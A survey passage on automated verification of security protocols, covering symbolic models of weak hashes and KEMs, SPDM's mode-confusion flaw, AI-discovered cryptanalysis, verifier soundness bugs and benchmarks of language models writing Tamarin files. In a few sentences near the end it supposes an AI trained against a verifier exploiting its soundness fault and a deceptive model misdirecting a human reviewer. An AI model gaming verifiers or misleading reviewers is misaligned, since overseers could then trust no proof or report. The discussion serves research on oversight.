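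In symbolic analysis, a primitive has only the properties that the user writes down as equations. The usual formal model of a hash function has no equations, so two different inputs never have the same hash and a hash reveals nothing about its input. Real hash functions are weaker than this model. Researchers have found collisions (two inputs with the same hash) for both MD5 and SHA-1, which are older but still in use.

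The ProVerif study of TLS 1.3 dealt with this by including a hash function that gives every input the same value. That is a crude substitute. Cheval, Cremers and colleagues, in *Hash Gone Bad*, published in 2023, note that it can produce unrealistic attacks and can also miss real ones, for instance when a protocol checks that two values differ. They instead gave the attacker separate powers, of four kinds:

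- *Collisions*: the attacker can find two inputs with the same hash. In a weak version some such pair merely exists, and in a stronger one the attacker chooses how both inputs begin.
- *Length extension*: given the hash of a text it has never seen, the attacker can compute the hash of that text with something added at the end. Most widely used hash functions allow this.
- *Output control*: the attacker can influence the hash itself, as it might if the function had a backdoor.
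- *Input leak*: the hash reveals its input.

Cheval and colleagues first wrote the simplest of these weaknesses as equations and tested 20 protocols in Tamarin. With the input leak left out, they found only one potential attack. The equations specified that a collision existed, for example, but did not let the attacker influence what the colliding messages contained. A real attacker has some control over the contents, which is what makes a collision useful.

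They then extended Tamarin and ProVerif so that the attacker could build collisions around chosen text. Combining the four kinds of power gives 264 attackers. For five of the protocols, a program tried them all and reported the weakest attacker that could break each property and the strongest that could not. Checking about 5,000 combinations took 150 minutes. Tamarin had to run on only 1,600 of them, because an attack that works for a weak attacker also works for every stronger one.

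Cheval and colleagues list ten main attacks, of which four were already known, one is a variant of a known attack, and five are new. They affect Sigma' (a textbook protocol similar to TLS), SSH (which secures remote logins), IKEv2 (which sets up encrypted network links), and an old interface of the photo site Flickr. Tamarin found each main attack in under a minute once it was given the right attacker model.

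In Sigma', each party signs a hash of the conversation. An attacker in the middle can choose its own messages so that the two sides see different conversations with the same hash, and each side then accepts the other's signature. This resembles the attack on draft 10 of TLS 1.3, except that there Charlie had to make the hashed messages identical. Finding a suitable collision takes about 2^39 steps for MD5 and 2^63.4 for SHA-1. In a new variant, each honest party thinks it started the conversation, and the attacker learns both session keys. Tamarin confirmed that adding each party's role to the signed data stops this variant.

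Other attacks do not depend on a weakness in the hash function. Tamarin normally treats ((a, b), c) and (a, (b, c)) as different messages, but a program that joins the parts into one string before hashing will hash the same string for both. In SSH, an attacker could move some text from the end of one party's list of algorithms to the start of the other's. The parties would disagree about what each had offered and still compute the same hash. Cheval and colleagues do not consider this practical in SSH, because it requires software that handles field lengths carelessly. An early version of the European Union's gateway for Covid-19 contact-tracing apps had a similar flaw, which its developers fixed before launch.

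The study found no new break serious enough to require a private warning to a vendor. It suggests this may be because people had already examined several of the protocols by hand. Telegram's key exchange, which uses SHA-1, withstood an attacker with every power except control over the hash output and completely unrestricted collisions. Hernández-Sánchez and Escobar (2025), in *Hash Functions Vulnerabilities*, have since used Maude-NPA, another protocol verifier, to study hash weaknesses.

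### Ciphertexts and keys with two meanings

Authenticated encryption is encryption that also lets the receiver detect any change to the ciphertext. Some widely used schemes do not guarantee that a ciphertext decrypts without error under only one key. With these schemes, someone who knows two keys can create a ciphertext that decrypts under both and gives a different message with each.

This rarely matters between two honest parties, but it mattered for Facebook's message franking, which lets users report abuse in encrypted chats. Facebook's server cannot read the chats, so it needs proof that a reported message is the one the user received. In 2018, researchers showed that the server and the user could see different messages, so an abuser could send something that moderators would never see.

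In 2023, Cremers, Dax and colleagues built symbolic models of such differences between schemes in *Automated Analysis of Protocols that use Authenticated Encryption*. Their method automatically found the attack on message franking and attacks on SFrame, which encrypts group calls, and YubiHSM, a device for storing keys. People had previously found these attacks only by manual inspection. The method also found undesirable behavior in several other protocols.

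Key encapsulation has a similar problem. A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) takes Bob's public key and produces a new secret key and a ciphertext from which only Bob can recover that key. The main replacements for Diffie-Hellman that should resist quantum computers are KEMs. The standard definition of a secure KEM, which comes from public-key encryption, guarantees that the attacker learns nothing about the secret key, but not that the key belongs to one particular public key or ciphertext.

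An attacker who can open one ciphertext may therefore be able to wrap the same secret key for someone else, much as Charlie re-encrypted Alice's first message for Bob. *Keeping Up with the KEMs* (2024) defines stronger properties that specify what a KEM's outputs must be tied to. It also presents a method for symbolically analyzing protocols whose KEMs have only some of these properties. An analyst can then check which properties a protocol relies on instead of assuming them all.

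### Signal's post-quantum handshake

The messaging service Signal published a new handshake called PQXDH in September 2023. An attacker might record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. To prevent this, PQXDH combines the Diffie-Hellman exchange of Signal's previous handshake with a KEM called Kyber. Bob may be offline when Alice first writes to him, so he leaves signed public keys of both kinds on Signal's server for her to fetch.

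Karthikeyan Bhargavan and three colleagues, one of them from Signal, analyzed the design with ProVerif and CryptoVerif, the same tools used in a study of TLS 1.3 he had worked on. They found two gaps in the published description.

Bob signs his Diffie-Hellman keys and his KEM keys with the same long-term key. The description did not require the two kinds of public key to look different when encoded as bytes, so in principle an attacker could pass off one kind as the other, and Bob's signature would still be valid. Signal's own apps use different formats for the two kinds, which prevents the attack there.

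The other gap was the KEM problem just described. An attacker who had stolen one of Bob's KEM private keys might use it to weaken later sessions in which Alice believed she was using a different key. Kyber prevents this by mixing Bob's public key into the secret key, but the description allowed other KEMs, and the standard security definition does not require them to do so.

Signal revised the text to require distinct encodings for the two kinds of key and to address KEMs that do not tie the secret key to the public key. The researchers then proved the revised design secure, including against an attacker who records messages and breaks the Diffie-Hellman part later. Neither gap had put Signal's users at risk, but an implementation of PQXDH based on the first version of the text and using different primitives could have been vulnerable. The proofs cover the design but not Signal's compiled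 code, which was the subject of separate proofs in 2026.

### When the primitive itself breaks

All these refined formal models start from a known weakness. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two new results on primitives. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview found both with little human help, at a cost of about $100,000 each. Neither result affects any system in production.

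The first attack is on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if anyone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice. Claude found such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice after about 60 hours of work.

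For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the estimated number of operations needed to recover the private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code should recover the key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack is still impractical against larger keys, because the number of operations it needs still grows exponentially with key size. But HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its intended level of security, which would remove much of its appeal.

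The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for data encrypted with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin it has. Claude improved the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. It removed a step in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. The attack does not apply to the full cipher, and nobody could carry it out even on seven rounds, because the victim would still have to encrypt 2^105 inputs chosen by the attacker.

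Green (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) considers the two results very different in quality. They also differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone can generate a HAWK-256 key and see whether the code recovers it. The AES attack takes too much computation to run. Claude found it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

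ProVerif and Tamarin would never report either result, however long they ran. A typical symbolic description of signatures consists of one equation:

```
checksign(sign(x, y), pk(y)) = true
```

In a symbolic model, an equation defines a signature on x made with the private key y as valid under the matching public key. The equation is the same for HAWK as for any other signature scheme, and it contains no lattice to search for symmetries. The attacker cannot work out y from `pk(y)` because no rule allows it. AES is likewise a function that takes a message and a key, with no rounds to attack. Symbolic analysis does not measure computational effort, so making an attack 800 times faster does not change the model.

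A user who learns that a signature scheme is broken can add a rule that gives the attacker the private keys, and Tamarin will then find what else fails. But Tamarin cannot detect that such a rule is needed. This matters if an AI system proposes both a protocol and a new primitive for it, because a symbolic proof would assume by default that the primitive is perfect.

The dependence on primitives is more explicit in computational analysis. A CryptoVerif proof bounds the attacker's chance of breaking a protocol partly in terms of the chance of breaking its primitives. If the protocol used HAWK-256, the proof would still be valid after July 2026, but the guarantee would be much weaker. The estimate for the primitive must come from cryptanalysis or a separate proof, and those proofs can be wrong too. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that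 language models tested on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers and other schemes to attack, found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the schemes.

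## SPDM device authentication: what it costs to verify a large protocol

A server's components, such as processors, graphics cards and network cards, often come from different manufacturers, and any of them could be counterfeit or run altered firmware. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets one component check the identity and firmware of another and then set up encrypted communication with it. The Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF), an industry group whose members include AMD, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, publishes the standard. Hardware makers, cloud companies and Linux support SPDM.

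Cas Cremers, Alexander Dax and Aurora Naska analyzed version 1.2.1 of SPDM in Tamarin. *Advancing Security Protocol Verification*, Dax's 2025 doctoral thesis, reports the effort, running times and crashes as well as the results, so SPDM is a good case for judging what a large verification requires.

### Four formal models without an attack

One device, the requester, opens an SPDM connection, and the other, the responder, answers. They first agree on a version and on algorithms. The requester can then fetch the responder's certificate, challenge it to sign a nonce, and ask for signed "measurements", such as a hash of the responder's current software. To exchange data in secret, the two devices also need a handshake, which borrows from TLS 1.3 and has three modes:

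- *Certificates*: the devices run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the responder signs the transcript. The requester signs only if the responder asks it to.
- *Pre-shared public keys*: the handshake is similar, but each device already has the other's public key from the factory.
- *Pre-shared symmetric keys*: both devices hold the same secret key and prove that they know it, without any public-key operations.

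Devices can run several sessions at once, replace their keys during a session, or go back to the start of the connection. The standard describes the messages and the conditions for sending them, but it has no state machine (a complete account of which step may follow which), so the researchers had to work one out from the text.

The analysis split SPDM into four formal models, one for checking a device and one for each handshake mode. The properties to be proved were authentication of the responder, integrity of the measurements, mutual authentication, and secrecy of the handshake keys. The attacker controlled the network and could obtain false certificates in the names of honest devices. Tamarin proved every property in all four models.

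### The flaw between the modes

The researchers then put everything into one formal model, in which devices can open any number of sessions in any of the three modes. This time Tamarin found an attack on mutual authentication.

The responder did not check that a handshake ended in the mode it started in. In certificate mode, the requester may stay anonymous. In symmetric-key mode, finishing the handshake counts as proof that the requester holds the shared key. An attacker with no secret keys could start in certificate mode and get the responder to finish in symmetric-key mode. The responder then treated the session as authenticated with a trusted partner, although the attacker knew the session keys.

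None of the four earlier formal models could have shown this, because each contained the handshake messages of at most one mode. The proofs for those models were correct and had taken about two thirds of the total effort. Some published theorems let analysts combine proofs about separate parts of a protocol, but Dax found none that applied to SPDM, whose parts share keys, transcripts and other stored data.

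To repair the protocol, the researchers proposed that the responder store the keys for each mode separately and check the mode at every step of the handshake. They confirmed the attack on DMTF's reference code and reported it in March 2023. DMTF registered it as a critical vulnerability, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. It corrected the code, and it corrected the standard in version 1.3.0. When the repair was added to the formal model, Tamarin proved all the main properties.

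The modeling language mattered too. Each Tamarin rule describes a single step, so the last step of one mode could follow the first step of another. In ProVerif, users write each role as a process whose steps come in a fixed order. Dax thinks that in such a language the team would have written the symmetric-key handshake as one continuous sequence and probably missed the attack. He recommends checking whether earlier analyses of TLS and payment cards left out possible steps in the same way.

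The researchers also added a check that each symmetric key works in only one direction, which rules out a counterpart of the Selfie attack on TLS 1.3. The proof therefore holds only if manufacturers install the keys that way.

### Ten months of work and three hours of computing

The four separate formal models took six to seven person-months, and the combined one took another three to four. The final version has about 3,800 lines, 71 rules and more than 40 lemmas, which makes it one of the largest Tamarin models so far. By Dax's count, the TLS 1.3 model has 63 rules and the WPA2 model has 69.

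The computing was cheap by comparison. On a server with 756 GB of memory, Tamarin proved all the main properties and their helper lemmas in under three hours. (The memory is what the server had, which is not a measure of what Tamarin used.) But the proofs became much slower when the researchers combined the modes:

| Property | Separate formal model (seconds) | Combined formal model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
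| Responder authentication before the handshake | 3 | 324 |
| Mutual authentication, certificates | 91 | 516 |
| Mutual authentication, public keys | 33 | 444 |
| Mutual authentication, symmetric keys | 13 | 267 |
| Key secrecy, certificates | 249 | 900 |
| Key secrecy, public keys | 18 | 931 |
| Key secrecy, symmetric keys | 10 | 538 |

The largest of the separate formal models has 41 rules, so the combined one is less than twice its size, but its proofs took between about 4 and 108 times as long because every added mode creates more ways for a device to have reached a given state. Before Tamarin starts proving a lemma, it works out the partial runs that could produce each fact. It found at most 129 of these in any separate formal model and 371 in the combined one, and loading them in a browser took over an hour. After a small edit to the file, Tamarin took several minutes to repeat this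 preparation. The graphical interface, which people normally use to find out why a proof is stuck, was almost unusable for a formal model of this size.

Even then, the researchers had to fix the number of certificates and pre-shared keys per device and allow only one round of data after the handshake. When they tried to allow more rounds, the preparation time grew exponentially, several proofs no longer finished, and Tamarin crashed whenever they tried to find out why. They also had to leave out the details of how devices negotiate algorithms, so the proofs do not rule out an attacker who forces two devices to use weak algorithms.

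The formal model also simplifies the protocol by labeling each key with its mode, which the standard does not do. The researchers justified the labels on the grounds that each key depends on the transcript, and the transcripts of the three modes always differ somewhere. Tamarin could have found these differences without the labels, but only deep inside long messages. The labels made them immediately detectable. Dax suggests that DMTF add such labels to the standard, since they separate the uses of keys more clearly and make proofs easier. An AI system designing a protocol could follow the same advice and choose a design that a verifier can handle.

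The SPDM analysis assumed perfect cryptographic primitives, as is usual. Dax also worked on the refined formal models of hash functions, authenticated encryption and KEMs, and writes that using several of them together is currently infeasible for any large protocol. For now, an analyst can study weak primitives in a small protocol or the interactions between modes in a large one, but not both at once.

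Some findings from the ten months of work did not come from Tamarin. For example, turning the standard into rules showed that it never clearly specifies which identifier refers to a device. Each device also contributes only two bytes to the session ID, too few to reliably prevent replays where the protocol depends on that ID.

### What keeps a search from ending

Because secrecy is undecidable for unlimited sessions, no improvement can guarantee that a search will end. Some protocol features make termination much less likely, with loops among the worst. An SPDM requester can request and check a certificate any number of times. When Tamarin works backwards from a checked certificate, it may keep finding possible earlier requests without ever reaching the beginning.

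People deal with loops by adding intermediate lemmas. Tamarin has to prove each lemma separately, but can then use it in later proofs instead of going around the loop again. The SPDM proofs also used lemmas about the order of events, the origin of keys and certificates, and the format of stored data. Proving mutual authentication in certificate mode took six lemmas. Roughly, these state that every stored certificate hash has the expected format, that the authority that signed the certificate existed beforehand, and that somebody had created the certificate. These facts seem obvious to a person, but without the lemmas Tamarin kept exploring cases in which certificates had no origin.

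The user can also tell Tamarin which steps to try first, or build the proof by hand. In *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) point out that all these forms of help require the user to understand both the protocol and Tamarin's inner workings, and usually take many failed attempts. Otherwise the user has to simplify the formal model until the search ends, and the resulting proof may establish less about the real protocol.

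Stored state has been particularly difficult for ProVerif to handle. According to Delaune, the StatVerif extension (2011) could handle only a fixed number of memory cells and was easily overwhelmed. GSVerif (2018) avoided this limit by automatically generating extra formulas about the state. ProVerif's 2022 version can take such formulas as axioms and use them earlier in a proof. Its developers also redesigned how it generates clauses, combines them, and discards those that a more general clause already covers. Delaune reports significant speed gains on large case studies but gives no figures.

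Algebraic operations cause a different problem. Exclusive-or (XOR) combines two strings of bits into one, and is popular in cheap devices such as radio tags because it takes so little computing. The order of the inputs does not matter, and anything combined with itself cancels out:

```
x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x
x ⊕ x = 0
```

Suppose Tamarin is searching for ways the attacker could have learned a ⊕ b. The attacker might have XORed a ⊕ c with c ⊕ b, where c can be any value, including a long XOR of other values. Ordinary encryption gives the attacker far fewer options. But a model that leaves out the rule that equal values cancel would miss every attack that depends on it.

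Theorists showed in 2003 that secrecy is decidable for protocols that use XOR when the number of sessions is fixed, but Delaune notes that many such procedures have apparently never been implemented. Küsters and Truderung's *Reducing Protocol Analysis with XOR to the XOR-free Case* (2008) let ProVerif analyze some of these protocols by translating them into equivalent problems without XOR. The translation worked only for a restricted class of protocols and, according to Delaune, only for secrecy. Tamarin gained built-in support for XOR in 2018. ProVerif followed in 2026 with an extension that covers secrecy and authentication but not yet privacy properties.

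Diffie-Hellman exchanges follow algebraic rules, and most verifiers support only some of them, leaving out the addition of exponents. To apply a rule, a verifier must determine whether two expressions can be made equal, and no program can always do this once all the Diffie-Hellman operations are included. Giampietro, Sasse and Basin (2026) therefore extended Tamarin with an approximation of the full set of operations, though the extended search may still never finish.

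### How often public files give an answer

Published case studies are mostly successes, so they are weak evidence of how often a verifier gives any answer. *CrypFormBench*, a benchmark for language models, provides a larger sample. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,549 files written for seven tools, from GitHub, other websites and the tools' own examples. They removed duplicates and badly formatted files, then ran each of the remaining 3,590 through its tool. The result was "safe" for 1,280 files and "unsafe" for 557, while 972 gave an error and 781 timed out. Only about half of the files produced a verdict, and of the files that ran without an error, 30% timed out.

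The total includes other symbolic tools (Scyther, AVISPA and Maude-NPA) and tools for computational proofs (CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt), so it is not a failure rate for Tamarin or ProVerif. Many of the errors may come from files written for old versions of a tool, which may not run on new ones. Li and colleagues tried several versions of Maude-NPA, CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt for this reason, but only one version of each of the others. The number of timeouts depends on the time limit, and a file whose author finished the proof by hand may well time out when a script runs it with a standard command.

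The numbers also don't measure how many real protocols are secure. Public collections contain exercises, unfinished drafts and famous broken protocols such as Needham-Schroeder, and a "safe" verdict may be vacuous. When Li and colleagues selected 700 files for the benchmark, they compared each verdict with published results on the protocol. They treated any disagreement as a mistake in the formal model and discarded the files they could not correct. Users can't check a newly invented protocol this way, because it has no published results to compare with.

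The sample does show that a file that looks like a formal model often gives no usable verdict, even though these files were published and most predate any serious use of language models. When the tools do work, they can be quick. Tamarin and Scyther usually finished the benchmark's files within about 20 seconds on a 64-core machine with 512 GB of memory, though some files for Maude-NPA and EasyCrypt took more than 400 seconds. These times cover only files that had already produced a verdict, so they leave out the hardest cases, and most of the files describe much smaller protocols than SPDM.

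### Learning to search for proofs

If much of the human effort goes into choosing what Tamarin should try next, a program might learn to do that. Cosler and colleagues built such a program, modeled on AlphaZero, the Google system that taught itself chess and Go. It treats a proof as a game in which each move is a proof step and the goal is to close every branch.

A neural network looks at the current state of the proof and makes two estimates: how promising each possible step is, and how far the state is from a complete proof. A tree search then decides which step to explore. For a state s and a possible step a, it calculates

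```
score(s, a) = V(s, a) / N(s, a)
            + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

and explores the step with the highest score. `N(s, a)` is the number of times the search has already tried the step, and `V(s, a)` is the sum of the values it found there, so the first term is the average result so far. In the second term, `p(a | s)` is the network's estimate of how promising the step is, `N(s)` is the total number of tries from this state, and `c` is a constant. The second term is large for a promising step that the search has rarely tried and shrinks as the number of tries grows. The search therefore begins with the network's guesses and relies more and more on its own results.

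Protocol proofs are harder to learn from than chess games or ordinary mathematics. Each step requires a lot of computation by Tamarin, so Cosler and colleagues' program cannot attempt millions of proofs. There are also few existing proofs to train on, whereas AlphaProof, a similar system for mathematics, had 80 million formal statements. The program therefore learns from its own attempts at the protocol it is trying to verify. Even a failed attempt can be useful, because it may contain branches that the program closed.

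Cosler and colleagues tested the program on 16 case studies, from classic protocols to difficult ones from recent papers. It proved more properties automatically than Tamarin's standard search, and its proofs were shorter than those from the standard search and from search strategies written by experts. The formal models stayed the same, so the shorter proofs are not a sign of vacuity.

This division of labor suits oversight well because the network only suggests steps, while Tamarin carries them out and checks the finished proof. A badly trained or even malicious network could waste time, but it could not make Tamarin accept a false property unless Tamarin had a fault. The network does not read a standard or decide which properties matter, so it would have saved only part of the ten months spent on SPDM. It also would not have helped with the four separate formal models of SPDM, because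 Tamarin's proofs succeeded there and the flaw lay outside the models.

### Errors in the verifier

Delaune reports that researchers recently discovered a soundness problem in Tamarin's optimization for XOR, citing a 2025 entry in the tool's public bug tracker. A soundness problem means that a verifier can report a false property as proved. With the optimization switched off, many searches no longer finished, so the developers had to revise the whole procedure. They later extended it to other operations that, like XOR, ignore the order and grouping of their inputs. Delaune names no published proof invalidated by the fault.

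A false proof is worse than a timeout because it looks the same as a real proof. The fault also shows why speed and reliability can conflict. Large proofs are possible only because developers keep adding shortcuts that let the tool skip cases, and a shortcut that skips a case it should have checked may hide an attack. The developers know this. In *builtin xor equational theory and partial deconstructions*, a thread on Tamarin's mailing list, a user asked about a search that considered impossible cases. The reply was that changing Tamarin to exclude them would need care, "as a mistake would impact soundness immediately".

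As with APG, a fault of this kind would do more harm when a program proposes many protocols than when an expert checks one. An AI system trained to produce protocols that pass the verifier might learn to produce designs that trigger the fault, even if nobody intended it.

One safeguard is to check results with a second, independent tool. Kobeissi (2026), in *From Toy to Instrument*, did this for Verifpal, a verifier he designed to be easy to use. He ran 885 secrecy checks on variations of 15 handshakes from Noise, a framework for building handshake protocols. With one or two sessions, a separate program reproduced every leak that Verifpal reported. ProVerif proved, for any number of sessions, all 290 of the corresponding properties that Verifpal had passed. Verifpal's passes alone would have been much weaker evidence, because it searches only a limited number of sessions and can miss attacks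 even within that limit.

Running two tools normally means writing the formal model twice. SAPIC+, a platform that Delaune describes as a first step towards making verifiers work together, is meant to reduce this duplication by connecting different tools. But SAPIC+ models are written in the process style that Dax thinks would have hidden the SPDM flaw. If an analyst modelled SPDM in that style and left out the switch between modes, Tamarin and ProVerif could both correctly prove the model secure and still miss the flaw in the protocol.

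## Language models that write the formal model or review the protocol

Analyzing SPDM took about ten months of expert work, much of it spent turning a standard into rules and lemmas. A language model might write those rules and lemmas in an hour. But as the Selfie attack on TLS 1.3 showed, a correct proof can miss a flaw if the formal model differs slightly from the real protocol. A machine-written formal model is therefore useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the intended protocol and goals.

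### From broken files to valid ones

One of the first tests was CryptoFormalEval, a benchmark that Cristian Curaba and three colleagues published in 2024. They validated its flawed protocols by hand and made them new so that a language model could not simply recall a published attack. The language model had to write a Tamarin file and use Tamarin to find the flaw. Xiao and colleagues point out that the benchmark describes protocols in the arrow notation used above for Needham-Schroeder, so the language model did not have to interpret a standard. The language models of the time still struggled. On the first protocol, Claude 3 Haiku could not write valid Tamarin code even with feedback. Claude 3 Opus did well until it had to copy the attack trace into a file, and then suggested a repair instead.

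Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-aided automatic modeling for security protocol verification*, also found that language models were bad at writing formal models directly. Their system, AutoSM, instead uses a language model to parse a prose description of the protocol. A person settles any ambiguities, and ordinary algorithms build the formal model in stages. Mao and colleagues proved these stages sound, so the main risk is a misreading of the text. AutoSM produced correct formal models for 10 of 18 real protocols. According to Xiao and colleagues, "correct" means that the properties verified on an expert's formal model still hold on the generated one. AutoSM does not have to determine those properties itself.

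Li and colleagues tested nine language models on CrypFormBench, which they built from the collection of public files described above. Its five tasks are explaining a formal model, writing one from a description, filling in missing parts, translating one into another tool's language, and correcting mistakes. When asked to write complete files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced files that ran in 15% of cases, and about 62% of the files that ran gave the right verdict. The task score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, which stays close to the lower one, so Claude scored 24.2 out of 100. Its overall score of 48.7 was the highest of the nine models. Only 5% of GPT-4o's files ran, but all of those gave the right verdict. Li and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was producing a file the tool could run.

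Newer language models have largely overcome that obstacle. In a 2026 test described below, Tamarin accepted 1 of 18 files generated with GPT-4o and all 18 generated with GPT-5.5. But a file that runs may still describe the wrong protocol, and that is harder to notice than a syntax error.

### Three agents and one verifier

MASTA, the system that Xiao and colleagues published in November 2026, turns a prose description into a finished Tamarin file with no human involvement. It has three agents, which run on the same language model, Qwen 3.5-plus, with different instructions:

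- The *Architect* lists the steps of the protocol and turns each one into a Tamarin rule.
- The *Auditor* extracts the security requirements from the same description and writes them as lemmas.
- The *Arbiter* writes no part of the file. It looks at Tamarin's latest results and decides which agent works next.

After adding each rule, the Architect runs Tamarin on an `exists-trace` lemma to confirm that an honest run is still possible. If it isn't, the newest rule is probably the cause. The Auditor writes all its lemmas before checking them together. When something fails, the Arbiter classifies the problem and assigns it to the agent responsible for that part of the file. The Arbiter also keeps a list of past assignments so that it doesn't repeat one in different words.

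In one run on a protocol from the ISO 9798 family, the Auditor overwrote four labels in the rules while adding its own. The check for an honest run would have failed without them. The Auditor reported its mistake, and the Arbiter stopped it and had the Architect restore the labels. This worked because the check used the lost labels, but the check would not have caught a missing `Secret` label.

To test MASTA, the researchers took 10 protocols that already had a Tamarin file and wrote a prose description of each in the style of an internet standard. They then made 139 altered versions with help from language models, and a human expert verified them. Of these, 101 change the messages but keep the protocol secure, and 38 contain a planted flaw. The researchers compared MASTA with three general-purpose coding agents, which had the same task instructions and the same limit of one hour per protocol.

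Xiao and colleagues scored the results with five metrics, each from 0 to 1:

- *M1, process fidelity*: how closely the generated list of steps matches the expert's. It is 1 minus the number of edits that would make the lists equal, divided by the length of the longer list. A list of ten steps with two superfluous ones scores 0.8.
- *M2, property consistency*: the share of the expert's lemmas that the system reproduced exactly, apart from the names of variables.
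- *M3, verification consistency*: how well Tamarin's verdicts on the generated file match those on the expert's file. A different verdict scores 0. A matching "proved" scores less than 1 if the proof has fewer steps than the expert's.
- *M4, operational mutations*: the share of the harmless changes that show up in the generated steps.
- *M5, vulnerability mutations*: the share of the flawed versions that count as detected.

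| | MASTA | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen 3.5-plus | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Qwen 3.5-plus |
| M1, steps | 0.829 | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.762 |
| M2, properties | 0.699 | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.430 |
| M3, verdicts | 0.567 | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.526 |
| M4, harmless changes | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.668 |
| M5, planted flaws | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.753 | 0.866 |

When both used the same language model, MASTA did better than OpenCode on every metric, so its organization into agents seems to help, most of all with writing lemmas. It also beat Codex and Claude Code on three of the five metrics, although they used stronger language models. It averaged 21 minutes and 10.5 runs of Tamarin per task.

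Xiao and colleagues also removed the Arbiter and had each agent evaluate its own work. In a test on five protocols, M2, M3 and M5 all fell to zero. They conclude that the Arbiter is essential, but OpenCode, which also has no Arbiter and evaluates its own work, scored 0.866 on planted flaws. The drop may have more to do with how the stripped-down version of MASTA was set up than with what such systems need in general.

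### What a "detected" flaw proves

The system detected all 38 planted flaws, which seems odd given that three in ten of its lemmas did not match the expert's and its verdict score was only 0.567. Part of the explanation is that M2 and M3 are strict. A lemma that has the same meaning as the expert's but a different form scores zero on M2, though this should be uncommon because the agents had a template for each kind of property (secrecy and Lowe's four grades of authentication). M3 also takes points off a correct proof just for being short, so the share of matching verdicts is probably somewhat higher than 0.567.

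The rest of the explanation is that M5 is lenient:

```
M5 =  flawed versions where at least one lemma
      that should fail does fail
      -----------------------------------------
      all flawed versions
```

M2 and M3 average over all lemmas, while M5 counts a flaw as detected if at least one lemma fails on the flawed version, for whatever reason. Suppose the flawed version were Lowe's repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol with Bob's name removed from message 2. Tamarin would find Lowe's attack in a faithful formal model. But a system might miss the change, keep Bob's name in the message, and omit Alice's check of it. Tamarin would then also report that authentication fails, and the flaw would count as detected. If the system omitted the same check when modeling the sound, repaired protocol, Tamarin would report the same attack.

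Mistakes in a formal model can therefore raise M5 while lowering M3. A system whose lemmas always failed would score a perfect 1.000 on M5. This is a real concern because, on one of the ten protocols, MASTA got full marks for detecting the planted flaws but scored 0.00 on M3. That M3 score means Tamarin's verdicts on the unaltered protocol either disagreed with the expert's or came from proofs so short that they earned almost no credit.

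Xiao and colleagues don't report how often MASTA raises a false alarm, meaning that it reports an attack on a secure protocol. Without that rate, readers can't judge how reliable its detections are. They write in an appendix that false positives on M5 are "constrained by Tamarin's objective verification verdicts" and that the other metrics account for the rest. But Tamarin's verdict is objective only about the file it receives, which may misrepresent the protocol. M3 penalizes false alarms on the ten original protocols, but it combines them with missed attacks, timeouts and short proofs in one number. The 101 harmless variants would have been a good test, because any attack reported on them would be a false alarm, but the study uses them only to check whether the changed steps appear in the output.

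A system that revises its file whenever a lemma fails might keep revising until the flaw is gone from the formal model. MASTA's perfect score rules out this danger, because at least one lemma still failed for each of the 38 flawed versions. The researchers could learn more from the same experiment by checking whether each attack trace uses the planted flaw.

The benchmark is also easier than real work in two ways. It includes only protocols that Tamarin can verify automatically within ten minutes, which excludes anything like SPDM or the WPA2 model. The researchers also wrote the descriptions for protocols that already had a formal model, so they knew what the text had to contain. 3GPP's text for 5G, by contrast, left out some of the most important properties.

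Some of the protocols are also well known, and the language models may have seen public Tamarin files for them during training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this but do not measure it. The altered versions give some protection, since a system that copied the published file would miss the changes. The best systems reproduced only about three quarters of the harmless changes, though the metric requires whole steps to match, so small errors would also lower the score.

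### Putting the doubtful choices before a person

*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, from September 2026, describes a system that keeps a person involved, as AutoSM did. A language model fills in a structured summary of the protocol, called the Protocol IR. The summary lists the messages, where each value comes from, what each party checks, which properties to prove and which keys the attacker may steal. A person corrects the summary, and the system then uses it to generate a formal model in the SAPIC+ language and runs Tamarin.

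A summary may have hundreds of fields, so the interface highlights those that most need attention. Each field has three scores between 0 and 1: how well the source text supports it, how well it fits the other fields, and how much a mistake in it would matter. The system combines them as

```
priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact
```

A field gets a priority of zero, however important it is, if the text directly supports it and it fits everything else. The formula works well for invented details but less well for a misreading in which every word comes from the text.

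The study includes such a misreading of the description of KEMTLS, a variant of TLS that authenticates with KEMs instead of signatures. According to the description, the server sends its certificate "in the same server-to-client flight" (a group of messages sent together) as its first reply. The language model put the server's long-term public key into that unencrypted reply, when it belongs in a separate, encrypted message. The interface flagged the related checks with a priority of 100%, which led the reviewer to the mistake, but it didn't flag the message itself because the text mentions everything in it. Tamarin could not have helped because it has no access to the text of the description.

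The evidence scores come partly from the language model that wrote the summary. The system also applies its own checks, such as whether a party uses a value before anyone has created it, and these can override a high score. But a deceptive language model could still cite convincing support for a false field and direct the reviewer's attention elsewhere.

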